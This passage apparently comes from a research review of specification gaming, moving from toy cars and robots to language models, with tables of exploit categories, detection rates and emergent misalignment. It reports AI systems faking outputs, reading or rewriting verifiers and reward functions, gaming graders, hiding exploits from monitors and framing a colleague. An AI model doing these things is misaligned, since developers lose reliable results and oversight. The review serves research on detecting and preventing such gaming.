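Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between their two groups "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment define the task together. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever across an endless plain. The researchers both enclosed the plain and penalized agents for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues put this case with the environment faults but say it could easily have gone with the flawed rewards. They would also have moved the StarCraft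 retreat to the other group if the researchers had stopped it with a penalty.

An exploit's classification depends partly on which repair a team chose, so two teams could classify the same behaviour differently. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case on a 1/10-scale car. The simulator lets the steering jump from one extreme to the other between two time steps, which no real steering motor can do. A policy that exploits this makes the physical car slalom.

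The fault is in the simulator, but Sivashangaran and colleagues fixed it by changing the reward. The car receives 5T² per step, where T is the throttle from 0 to 1. It receives −2 instead if the product of its last two steering commands, each between −1 and 1, is exactly −1, which happens only when the steering goes straight from one limit to the other. As printed, the formula would not penalize a car that steered to 99 percent of the limit each way, since the product would be −0.98, or one that centred the steering for one step in between. Limiting the steering speed in the simulator would close both loopholes.

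Dharna and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers trained an agent to control the plasma in a fusion reactor. The agent used magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The team removed those coils from the agent's available actions and retrained it, a repair of neither kind. Driving platforms often restrict actions in this way. DeepRacer's car, for example, can only drive forward.

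### Six cases sorted four ways

The next table applies the four classifications to six cases from driving and small robots. A dagger marks a placement by the researchers who use the scheme, and the other placements follow from their definitions.

| Case | Cause | Goodhart mechanism | Error in the reward | What to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | Shaping† | Extremal† | Ontological | Reward† |
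| Simulated bicycle | Shaping | Extremal | Scope or misweighting | Reward |
| Lego robot | Incomplete outcome | Extremal | Ontological | Reward |
| Roomba | Incomplete outcome or wrong assumption | Extremal or causal | Scope | Reward or environment |
| Highway merge | Incomplete outcome | Extremal | Ontological† | Reward |
| Stalled vehicles | Incomplete outcome | Extremal | Ontological or misweighting | Reward |

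All six cases can count as both extremal Goodhart and flawed rewards, so neither category helps a designer tell them apart. The Goodhart label suggests keeping the agent close to familiar behaviour as a general precaution, as Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty does, but it doesn't show which term in the reward to rewrite.

The Roomba is the hardest case to classify. Its reward counted collisions only at the front, which is a scope error. Its owner may also have assumed that the bumpers would register any collision, which would be a wrong assumption about the world. The Goodhart mechanism is extremal if one treats reversing as an unusual situation in which bumper presses no longer track collisions, and causal if one treats it as a way to prevent the presses without preventing the collisions. There is also more than one possible repair, since the owner could reward forward motion or fit a rear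 bumper.

The bicycle's reward counted movement towards the goal but not movement away from it. One can describe this as measuring progress over only half of each circle or as giving retreat a weight of zero. The same ambiguity applies to the simulated traffic of Lu and colleagues, where the speed score did not account for whether vehicles still moved realistically. It hardly affects the repair in either case, because the designer has to add what is missing under both descriptions.

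The table lists the boat's exploit under flawed rewards, as Dharna and colleagues do, although they point out that the exploit also depended on the course's layout.

For these six cases, the three types of reward error give the most specific advice. A designer who finds misweighting should change the reward's weights. A scope error requires wider measurement, such as counting the bicycle's retreats or the Roomba's rear collisions. An ontological error requires a different measure, such as finishing the race instead of hitting targets, or commute time instead of mean speed.

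This advice assumes that the environment works as intended and that the designer can measure the right thing, which Vamplew could not do with the Lego robot's sensors. It therefore makes sense to check first whether the agent is exploiting a bug or a missing constraint, and to look for the type of reward error only if it is not. Knox and colleagues' eight checks for driving rewards can catch some reward errors before training starts.

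### Which exploits cheap driving platforms produce

Toy cars and driving simulators readily produce exploits of badly designed rewards. A faulty reward takes only a few lines of code, and an agent that controls only steering and speed can already circle, stall, weave or block a road. Exploits of the environment are also easy to find, because low-cost simulators leave so much out. Examples include the model car's impossible steering and the cars in PufferDrive that drove round the end of the line representing a red light.

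Exploits that deceive an evaluator are rare on these platforms because the reward usually doesn't depend on an evaluator's judgment. DeepRacer, CARLA and Flow compute it from the simulator's own records. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object could fool its evaluators because they saw it from a single viewpoint. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Low-cost robot arms are better than cars for studying such exploits, since a person or a trained classifier often decides whether the arm has succeeded.

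Collusion is also rare, because it needs several learning systems with a shared interest. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment with two robot controllers and an adversary that could disturb either one. The adversary and one controller both received more reward when the other controller did worse. The adversary apparently learned to tell the two controllers apart and pushed the other controller harder, though the researchers never fully established how. Something similar could happen in a racing simulator with several learning cars if the reward favored two of them cooperating against a third.

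A driving agent can rarely alter its own reward, because its steering and speed commands cannot reach the code that calculates the reward. Krakovna once suggested that the list contained no real case of an agent taking control of its reward channel probably because the agents' actions were limited. Systems that write programs can reach much more. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, found where the computer's memory held the correct answer used for checking and changed it to one that was easier to match.

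Language models have gone further and rewritten their own reward functions without being trained to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. The models then rewrote their reward functions in less than 1 percent of trials, but neither retraining them not to game the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behavior. The review cautions that such a training sequence is artificial and may not arise naturally.

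Researchers can deliberately build the rarer opportunities for exploits into a low-cost environment. The gridworld suite by Leike and colleagues includes a task that tests whether an agent behaves differently when its supervisor is absent, and the bucket in the tomato task lets the agent corrupt its own observations. A driving version might include a spot on the road that switches off the lane-departure detector, while researchers keep a separate count of departures that the agent cannot see. Such an experiment could measure how often agents learn to use the switch, but not whether they would find a comparable weakness that nobody had planted.

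## What the platforms cost and whether their results can be reproduced

A training run costs about a dollar on some of these platforms, while on others someone has to watch a robot for more than an hour. This difference matters because researchers need repeated runs to estimate how often an exploit occurs.

### Hardware, software and computing time

The current version of DeepRacer trains its cars on rented computers. The *Cost* page of AWS's setup guide lists the default computer at $0.714 per hour and assumes 90 minutes of training per car, so one run costs about $1.07. For a group of 25 users, AWS gives two estimates of the monthly cost per person, $7.78 and $6.91. The lower estimate fits the listed prices. The higher one includes $174.80 for computing and storage, which come to $153.13 at those prices.

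RoboRacer cars cost far more. RoboRacer's *Bill of Materials* recommends a Traxxas Slash chassis with an NVIDIA Jetson Xavier NX computer. HMCL-UNIST's *Parts List*, from a South Korean university team, prices the parts of a similar car, apparently in won. The cheapest chassis, a computer, a laser scanner and a motor controller together cost about 5 million won, with the laser scanner accounting for nearly half. The total is roughly £2,500 at the exchange rate implied by the one item the list also prices in pounds.

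Charles and colleagues put RoboRacer in a middle cost class, between Duckietown and full-size racing cars. For comparison, Dittert and colleagues say the robots that research laboratories usually buy cost from $10,000 to over $200,000.

An empty cell in the table means that the source gives no figure.

| Platform | Hardware price | Licence | Training time | Computer for training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
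| DeepRacer simulator | None, but $0.714 per hour of computing | Open source | 1.5 hours | Rented from AWS (ml.c7i.4xlarge) | AWS, 2026 guide |
| Lego robots (BricksRL) | From about $400 | Open source | Usually under 2 hours | Ordinary laptop | Dittert and colleagues, 2024 |
| Car similar to RoboRacer | About 5 million won for four main parts | | | | HMCL-UNIST, undated |
| MicroRacer | None | Open source | | Laptop with a GTX 1060 graphics card | Asperti and Del Brutto, 2022 |
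| Merge road in Flow | None | | 5 to 10 hours, depending on the method | | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |

These prices leave out labour. A simulated car restarts by itself, so one computer can train many cars overnight. A physical robot usually needs someone to recharge it, repair it and put it back at the start.

### Does the code still run?

OpenAI published its post on CoastRunners without code, and the software behind the experiment is now obsolete. The agent played in Universe, a system that could turn almost any program into a training environment. When OpenAI launched Universe in 2016, it wrote that people could freely run almost all of the environments that were ready for reinforcement learning. It later dropped Universe in favour of a newer library, *Gym Retro*, which supports only Python 3.6 to 3.8 and whose repository has been read-only since 29 May 2026.

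Retro would not have fully replaced Universe, because it runs classic video games in emulators and CoastRunners was a web game. According to OpenAI, Universe ran its Flash games in a Chrome browser with Flash enabled. If CoastRunners was one of them, repeating the experiment would require the Flash plug-in, which browsers no longer support.

The gridworld version of the boat race is easier to reproduce today than the original, because its rules are short enough that a researcher could rewrite the environment from a description. Dittert and colleagues published code, building plans and videos for their Lego robots. Asperti and Del Brutto published MicroRacer, which needs only a few common Python libraries.

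Public code also lets other people find mistakes, such as the barely trained discriminator that Liu and colleagues found in ORPO. Readers could not have noticed this from the paper alone.

Developers also sometimes stop maintaining their code. According to the Farama Foundation, nobody was maintaining OpenAI's Gym by late 2020. OpenAI handed it to outside developers in early 2021, and their successor library, Gymnasium, is still in use, but nobody took over Universe in the same way.

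Recent results on language models may also become hard to reproduce. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) comes with public code for all eight of its test settings, but it tests commercial models such as Grok 4, which companies can withdraw at any time.

### The end of the managed DeepRacer service

DeepRacer users have already lost a platform in this way. Until 2025 they trained cars through AWS's website, on a simulator that AWS ran. In 2024 AWS announced that this access would end in December 2025 and that it would release the source code (HKU SPACE AI Hub, *Celebrating the final AWS DeepRacer League championship and road ahead*). In September 2025, Crowe's *AWS RoboMaker shuts down after failing to gain traction* reported that AWS had also closed RoboMaker, the cloud service that had run the simulator.

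AWS says that the managed service disappeared from its console on 15 December 2025 and that amazon.com no longer sells the cars. The replacement is DeepRacer on AWS, an open-source package that users install in their own AWS accounts. Its guide, AWS's *Overview* (2026), dates from January 2026. According to AWS, a user submits a reward function, and AWS's SageMaker AI service trains and evaluates the car.

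AWS's FAQ about the new version still lists RoboMaker as the source of the simulator, months after that service closed. In AWS's newer description, SageMaker AI handles both training and evaluation, so the FAQ is probably out of date on this point.

The new arrangement lets a research team with the source code keep one version of the simulator for a whole study, whereas users of the old service had to accept whatever version AWS was running. But the package still depends on paid AWS services, which AWS can discontinue, as it did RoboMaker.

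Volunteers offer a version that avoids this dependence. AWS DeepRacer Community's *Installing Deepracer-for-Cloud* says it can train cars in the cloud or on a local computer, with or without a graphics card. In 2022, Asperti and Del Brutto found the community's local version extremely complex and hard to install, partly because it consisted of four separate containers.

Experiments on the physical car are harder to continue. Laboratories that own one can still use it, and the documentation lists its software under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, but the software uses Python 3.8, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2024. Other laboratories will have to find a used car or adapt another vehicle. The new package lets users download trained policies to run on either, but a different vehicle will have different motors, tyres and camera positions.

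### Does the exploit recur with new random seeds?

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In reinforcement learning, it determines the initial weights of the neural network, the agent's exploratory moves and often the starting point of each episode.

Small differences at the start of training can grow because the agent collects its own training data. Suppose two boats train on CoastRunners with the same reward and the same algorithm. One happens to drift into the lagoon early, scores well there, returns more often and learns to time its circles. The other happens to miss the lagoon, learns to race and may never gather the experience it would need to learn the exploit.

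Two runs with the same seed can still differ. Graphics cards can add the same numbers in a different order, which causes tiny rounding errors that grow as the run continues.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained ten agents to control a simulated running robot, varying only the random seed. They then split the agents into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The two averaged curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016).

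Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues examined the problem on a larger scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They trained several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and drew small samples from the results. Median scores varied so much between samples that comparing only a handful of runs could make the worse algorithm look better.

Cheap robots have the same problem. Dittert and colleagues used three algorithms to train their Lego arm to reach a pose, with five seeds per algorithm. The average rewards were −20 for TD3, −28 for SAC and −55 for DroQ, with standard deviations of 31, 37 and 62. With so few seeds, these differences could easily be due to chance. The standard deviations also pool five test episodes from each seed, so a reader cannot tell whether a few seeds failed completely or every trained arm failed occasionally.

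A study with few runs can miss an exploit. If an exploit appears in one run in five, the probability that it appears in none of five independent runs is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so about one in three five-run studies would report no exploit.

| How often the exploit appears | Missed in 3 runs | Missed in 5 runs | Missed in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 2 | 13% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
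| 1 run in 5 | 51% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 1 run in 10 | 73% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 1 run in 20 | 86% | 77% | 60% | 59 |

This also affects tests of remedies. One of the penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues tested on the merge road gave results consistent with a blocked ramp in one run out of five. If that is the true rate, another team running five new seeds would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no such result, and the penalty would look completely reliable.

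Five runs give only a rough estimate of how often a result will recur, even when they all agree. All five of Laidlaw and colleagues' unpenalized agents did badly on the merge road, but if each agent had only a 55 percent chance of doing badly, all five would still do so about one time in twenty.

Comparisons need even more runs. Suppose small networks game a reward in one run of five and large networks in four of five. If network size had no effect, randomly dividing the same ten results into two groups of five would produce a gap at least this wide about 21 percent of the time. With ten runs per size and the same proportions, the figure falls to 2 percent. A study of phase transitions therefore needs at least ten runs on each side of the supposed threshold, unless the two sides differ almost completely.

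Common ways of summarizing runs can also hide exploits. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. It suits comparisons between algorithms because a few extreme results do not distort it. But if 4 of 20 cars block the ramp, the interquartile mean of the true reward leaves out all four, and a median would not reveal them either. Leike and colleagues discarded the worst quarter of their runs, which carries the same risk, though the exploit was so common that it remained visible.

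Fourteen 90-minute runs of DeepRacer would cost about $15 in computing time, while fourteen 70-minute runs of the Lego walker would take more than 16 hours on the robot. Simulators are therefore better for estimating how often an exploit occurs, and a physical robot can then test a few of the resulting policies.

### Does it recur on another simulator or a physical car?

A researcher can test whether a behaviour survives in new conditions by moving the trained policy to another platform. Sisask and colleagues' cars, for example, learned to drive round the end of a red-light line in PufferDrive and still did so in CARLA. To test whether the reward leads to the exploit again, the researcher can train a new policy on the second platform with the same reward.

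Retraining in a different simulator can help identify the cause of an exploit. A reward that gives a point for every step on the track should favour slow laps in any simulator. An exploit that depends on a physics error, such as steering that jumps instantly from left to right, should disappear in a simulator without that error. If it persists, the researcher probably misdiagnosed it.

Comparing two simulators is fair only if both include whatever the exploit needs. Charles and colleagues compare eight simulators that RoboRacer teams use. F1TENTH Gym is two-dimensional and has a simulated laser scanner but no camera, while CARLA is three-dimensional and produces realistic camera images. A policy that exploits a detail of the camera image could therefore not run in F1TENTH Gym. Simulators also differ in how they model the grip between tyre and road. Charles and colleagues list grip modelling,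 sensor noise and changing light among the reasons policies fail on real cars.

A new version of the same simulator can change the result too. Gymnasium numbers the versions of its environments, so a later team can check whether it is using the same one. The physics engine's version also matters, because an update may remove the error that an agent exploited.

An exploit can depend on the track as much as on the physics, as it did in CoastRunners. MicroRacer generates a new track for every episode, so a policy that does well there cannot depend on a particular corner. A researcher who finds an exploit on a fixed track could use random tracks to learn whether the reward or the layout is responsible.

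Physical cars and their surroundings change during an experiment. The battery runs down. The tyres wear and pick up dust, so the car slides sooner. Sunlight moves across the floor and changes the camera image the policy relies on. If a team tests a weaving policy in the morning and a corrected one in the afternoon, the car may drive straighter in the afternoon only because its battery is weaker and it is moving more slowly. Alternating between the two policies and starting each trial at the same battery charge would prevent this.

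Dittert and colleagues acknowledge that Lego robots have loose gears and imprecise joints. Another laboratory can easily build the same design from standard parts and published plans, but the two copies will not move in exactly the same way. An exploit that appears on both is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one machine.

### Exploits known only from a post or a video

Some of the most widely repeated cases come with nothing to rerun. *Specification Gaming Examples* gives a source for each entry. Vamplew's Lego robot comes from a paper, but the Roomba comes from a social media post. A YouTube video is the source for a simulated creature that was supposed to cling to the ceiling but used a physics bug to escape from the scene. A comment on the discussion site Hacker News is the source for a program that apparently identified images by where they were stored on a hard disk.

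A video is better evidence than a post because it shows the behaviour, but it does not show the reward, so a viewer cannot rule out an ordinary programming error or poor learning. Neither source shows how many attempts came before the one somebody chose to share.

Details also change as people retell a case. In the list, the simulated bicycle circles its goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm described it circling the starting point. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI showed a web game in its post and said the experiment used Universe. Neither error affects the main lesson, but anyone repeating the experiments from these descriptions would build the wrong environment.

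Dharna and colleagues set out in 2026 to document such stories more reliably. They wrote in their public call for contributions that researchers usually pass these stories on by word of mouth, so nobody knows how accurate they are. They asked the people who had done the experiments for accounts, quoted those accounts directly and listed the source of each. They also opened a public repository for future cases.

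First-hand accounts reduce the risk of invention and distortion, but they do not show how often an exploit occurs, because the call was specifically for surprising behaviour. For CoastRunners, the collection relies on the 2016 post, so it adds no new runs.

Anecdotes are most useful as suggestions for experiments, and some would take little time or equipment to test. A BricksRL two-wheeler has independently controlled motors, much like Vamplew's robot, and would need only a sensor that can detect a painted path. If training took 15 minutes, as it did for the two-wheeler's simplest task, 14 runs would take three and a half hours. Those runs would be enough to show whether reversing along the first straight is common or rare.

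### What a study should report

Incomplete reporting is common, as the audit of driving rewards found. A study of specification gaming should report at least:

- the code for the proxy reward and the true reward, with the discount factor, the time step and the rule for ending an episode
- the versions of the simulator and libraries, the algorithm's settings and the computer used
- both returns for every run, including runs that failed or that the researchers left out of their averages
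- a definition of the exploit that another person could apply, and the number of runs that met it
- the rule for choosing any policy that the study tests further or shows in a video
- the result of training on the true reward in the same environment
- for physical robots, the number of trials, the battery charge, the state of the tyres, the surface and the lighting
- the trained policies and a recording of at least one complete episode with the exploit.

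## Do the findings carry over to large models?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a huge collection of writing. Developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, and a grader, which may be a set of automated tests or another language model, returns a reward. The policy is the language model, and its actions are the words it writes and the commands it runs.

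These models are vastly larger than driving networks. The merge-road network of Laidlaw and colleagues had roughly a million parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model with just over a trillion. Findings from driving might hold for such models in some respects and not in others, so the question splits into four:

- Does gaming have the same cause?
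- Does it grow with capability?
- Do the same exploits recur?
- Do remedies keep their effect?

### Does gaming have the same cause?

Driving agents gamed their rewards when the proxy differed from what the designers wanted and training found behaviour that exploited the difference. *SimHack*, published in October 2026, recreates these conditions for small language models that learn to solve programming exercises. Every attempt earns

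0.5 × C + 3 × P,

where C is 1 if the program compiles and P is 1 if it passes either the full set of tests or a weaker check. Otherwise they are 0.

In one version, the prompt mentions a test function without showing it. If the model writes its own function with that name, the weaker check runs it, so the model can earn the full 3.5 points by writing one that accepts any answer. In the other version, the prompt shows some example tests, and the model can write a program that simply returns their answers.

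An honest solution also earns 3.5 points, the same as an exploit, just as laps and dithering earn equal reward in the gridworld boat race. Exploits still came to dominate many training runs. They are probably easier to learn, because one trick works on many exercises while each honest solution needs its own algorithm.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, from May 2026, examines whether reinforcement learning also makes models game tasks outside their training. It uses eight settings:

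| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the rating link more often from an angry customer than from a friendly one |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a different email assistant |
| Sales | Recording invalid sales to reach a quota |
| Easy programming | Passing all the tests, including one that expects a wrong output |
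| Hard programming | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice: answers | Choosing a wrong answer that the grader is known to reward |
| Multiple choice: actions | Choosing a misaligned action because it brings high reward |

The researchers compared four pairs of models with publicly available weights. In each pair, a developer had made the second model from the first by reinforcement learning, in one case combined with another method. The second model's rate of gaming was 32 to 170 percent higher than the first's. On average, gaming rose by 301 percent in the three coding settings, which include data entry, and by 43 percent in the other five. The rise was therefore largest on tasks that resembled the training, which had included programming problems.

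Part of the increase may reflect the models' greater skill. Before reinforcement learning, they had more trouble making progress on complicated tasks such as data entry, and a model that makes too little progress on a task cannot game it. The researchers also lacked access to the leading commercial models' training data, so they could not tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits or the models had learned a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

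A grader that reads text can introduce errors that DeepRacer's simulator cannot. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examines training in which one model checks another's answers against a list of criteria. Weak checkers gave credit where stronger ones did not, for example when an answer met only part of a criterion. Training with a weak checker produced large gains in proxy reward that did not carry over to the stronger checkers. Using a stronger checker in training greatly reduced this gaming but did not eliminate it. The gaming still results from a difference between proxy and true reward, but here that difference comes from the checker's judgement as well as the criteria.

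### Does gaming grow with capability?

In traffic simulations, Pan and colleagues found that larger networks did more harm under three of four faulty rewards, each time with a sudden change in behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* varied how much language models reason before they answer. For three of the six models tested, the low setting allowed 2,480 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning and the high setting allowed 16,000.

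Overall, all six models gamed more often at the high reasoning setting, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Every model also had at least one task in which more reasoning reduced gaming. In the sales task, for example, more reasoning made the two Claude models game less but made OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro game more. With no reasoning, the Claude models gamed at least as often as at the high setting.

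More reasoning gives a language model time to find an exploit, but also time to reconsider using it. A driving network can't reconsider in this way, which may be one reason the trend is weaker in language models. The two experiments also vary different things. Pan and colleagues trained separate networks of different sizes, whereas a longer chain of reasoning leaves the network unchanged.

Training methods seem to matter too. Among the leading commercial models, xAI's Grok 4 gamed the most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 gamed the least. These models all date from 2025, so the ranking and the rates may not hold for current models.

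Even in small agents, gaming usually emerges gradually during training. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, studied five algorithms in 15 classic environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. Gaming emerged gradually in 67 percent of cases, suddenly in 24 percent and intermittently in 9 percent. These results do not contradict the traffic result, which compares networks of different sizes rather than stages of training. The language-model study does not show whether gaming emerges suddenly or gradually during training.

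### Predicting when gaming begins

*SimHack* defines the onset of gaming as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploit the loophole. Models that already gamed often before training did not always reach onset first, and even runs with identical settings reached it at different times.

More attempts per exercise led to earlier onset. If an exploit turns up once in 1,000 attempts, a model has a 1.6 percent chance of finding it in 16 attempts and a 6.2 percent chance in 64. Starting with easy exercises also led to earlier onset than many other orders, perhaps because honest solutions become scarce when only hard exercises remain.

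The main simulator predicts when a model will start exploiting loopholes, without training that model. For each exercise, it tracks the probabilities that the model solves it correctly, exploits the loophole or does something else. At each simulated step, it samples some attempts from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using rules fitted to real training runs. Rewarding an exploit on one exercise can make exploits more likely on others.

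The researchers fitted these rules to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and predicted onset for a model with 4 billion, under eight training set-ups. They compared the simulator with the more expensive method of training the larger model five times and using those runs to predict five others.

| Prediction from | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across set-ups |
|---|---|---|
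| Simulator fitted to the smaller model | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the larger model | 23.5% | 0.67 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean the prediction put all eight set-ups in the right order. The researchers also used the simulator to choose four new exercise orders, which delayed onset in real training by 96.6 percent on average compared with four ordinary ones.

Cheap runs can therefore be informative about more expensive ones. But both models trained on the same pool of exercises with the same known loopholes, and the larger was less than seven times the size of the smaller. Predicting an exploit that nobody has seen, or applying findings from a racing car to a language model, is a much bigger step.

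### Do the same exploits recur?

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched for exploits in 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks. In each task, a model uses a computer's command line to do a job such as configuring a service, and a program called a verifier checks the result. The researchers added an instruction to look for ways to pass the verifier without solving the task as intended, and ran more than 40,000 trials. They found candidate exploits in 395 tasks. After further trials and checks, they confirmed 331 tasks as exploitable, or 18 percent of the 1,860.

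The resulting dataset, released in April 2026, contains 3,632 successful exploits by three models, grouped into eleven categories that can overlap. The table lists seven of these categories, each with the closest case from driving or robotics.

| Exploit | Number | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes the tests but contains no real logic | 2,243 | A parked car that earns reward for its position and heading |
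| Made-up outputs | 1,071 | A robot hand that only appears to grasp an object |
| Meeting the letter of the task but not its intent | 849 | Cars that drive round the end of a red-light line |
| Reading the verifier's code or the answers | 529 | None |
| Replacing system programs or code libraries | 428 | None |
| A trivially simple method that happens to pass | 339 | The Lego robot that shuttles along one straight |
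| Manipulating timers, counters or scores | 236 | None |

The three most common categories resemble exploits that toy cars and robots have produced. The categories without such a counterpart require access to files and programs.

The researchers told the models to look for exploits, so these numbers measure the models' ability to exploit tasks, not how often they would do so unasked. The models also differed in how closely they followed the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 42 percent of its attempts, compared with 2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A task may also have an exploit that no model found.

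Xiaomi reports exploits that arose without such an instruction. When its model had to fix a bug in a public program, it sometimes obtained the published fix. In one case, the bug was in pytest, a tool for testing Python code, and the model installed a newer version and read its source code. Many human programmers would do the same, and it counts as gaming only because the developers wanted the model to work out the fix from the bug report and the old code. This exploit has no counterpart in a racing simulator, where the car has no finished lap to copy.

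### Do remedies keep their effect?

Removing the loophole still works, but it takes far more effort when the agent can use a whole computer. Xiaomi deleted leftover files that might reveal a solution, removed later versions of the code and restricted network access. It then had another AI agent attack the training environments. Each round of repairs exposed more weaknesses, and Xiaomi continued until that agent could no longer find an exploit.

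During training, a grader cancelled the reward for any confirmed exploit, and regular audits were used to find new ones. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout, even in the trillion-parameter model, but that figure excludes exploits the grader missed. Xiaomi had also trained the model beforehand on corrected examples of its own gaming, so the result does not show how much each precaution contributed.

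Developers can also ask a language model not to exploit a task, which they can't do with a driving network. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tested two forms of this request. One told the model what to do if it could not complete the task, such as skipping the item with the missing description. In data entry, this cut gaming to 7 percent for Grok and below 3 percent for every other model. It worked less well in the programming settings. Across the three settings where the researchers tried it, only models from OpenAI and xAI clearly improved.

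The other form named the exploit and forbade it. Gaming fell in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. It dropped almost to zero in the sales task, but only slightly in programming. The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because a developer cannot forbid an exploit that nobody has thought of.

Language models may learn to use exploits they were told not to use if further training rewards them. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, described several exploits to four language models, asked the models not to use them and then trained them on programming tasks where the exploits earned reward. All four learned to use the exploits.

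The same experiment tested a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from its original action probabilities. It tried three strengths, including zero, and the models learned the exploits under most of them. On the merge road, a penalty of this kind had prevented most of the harm at its best setting, as had the penalty on visits that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. A stronger penalty might have worked on these models too. But at the highest setting tested, the models more often used an exploit without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

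### Detecting exploits from what a model writes

Written reasoning helps with detecting specification gaming, but driving networks don't produce any. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious records of honest and exploitative attempts were. It rated a randomly chosen exploit as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest attempt 97 percent of the time. The detectors that Pan and colleagues tested in simulated traffic scored between 53 and 89 percent on the same measure.

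When the researchers removed everything except the commands and their results, the score fell only to 92 percent. The loss is larger at a practical threshold that lets the monitor wrongly flag 5 percent of honest attempts, where it catches 82 percent of exploits with the reasoning and 44 percent without it. Detection may also be harder outside this dataset, because a model told to find an exploit has little reason to conceal its purpose.

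*SimHack* warns that if a monitor is part of the reward, models may learn to hide exploits from it instead of giving them up. Pan and colleagues foresaw this problem for their own detectors.

Shihab and colleagues tested six automatic detectors in their classic environments. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and judged 21.3 percent of them to be gaming. Of the episodes the detectors flagged in this set, 78.4 percent were gaming according to the experts, and the detectors found 81.7 percent of all the gaming episodes. Another 13,091 episodes had no expert labels, so the researchers counted an episode as gaming if at least three detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and base their accuracy figures on the expert labels alone.

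Two of the detectors compare the proxy reward with the true reward, and removing either one reduced accuracy more than removing any other detector. This limits the method's use for language models, where developers often have no true reward to compare with.

All these figures come from the July 2025 version, which does not cover language models. The January 2026 revision, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, extends the work to language models. It repeats the figures of 78.4 and 81.7 percent but attributes them to stress tests of the evaluator instead of the six detectors. Both figures still describe classic environments, so they are not detection rates for language models, and the two versions are not independent confirmations.

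### Gaming a score the model has only read about

Unlike a DeepRacer car, which learns to game a reward by receiving it thousands of times, a language model can game a score it has only read about, with no further training. In the data-entry setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that one of the articles it had to summarize was missing. It opened the grading program's file, saw that the program checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary in that format.

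The customer-service setting is subtler because no single action is clearly wrong. The researchers measured how much more often a model left out the rating link for the angry customer than for the friendly one, and counted negative differences as zero. This slightly overstates gaming, since chance differences count only when the link is left out more often for the angry customer.

Language models may also recognize that an action is unwanted, or that they are being tested. In the email setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. Such remarks were extremely rare, but a model can suspect a test without saying so, and developers publish little or none of the reasoning of most commercial models. If suspicion makes a model behave better, a test will underestimate how much it games in ordinary use. Experiments on small steering networks don't have this problem, because such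 networks can't suspect a test.

### Does the habit spread to other conduct?

A model that learns one exploit may become more likely to use others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty verifier, and one secure verifier. The researchers trained models on some exploits and tested them on the rest. After training, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used the unfamiliar exploits more often whether or not they were prompted to, while Alibaba's Qwen models did so only when prompted.

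Gaming may also lead to other kinds of misconduct, which would be more serious. Anthropic reported this in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The researchers taught models about several exploits, either in the prompt or through training on invented documents, and then trained them in the company's real programming environments. Models that learned to use the exploits also behaved badly in unrelated tests.

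Anthropic's models and training environments are not public, so Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment in March 2026 with public ones. They used two sizes of the openly documented Olmo model and two of GPT-OSS. After training on the invented documents, each Olmo model learned the exploits in both of its runs. Neither GPT-OSS model learned them, even though one has 120 billion parameters and the smaller Olmo has only 7 billion.

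The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved across six tests. One of these tests whether the model will frame a colleague.

| Model and run | Average of all six tests | Framing a colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
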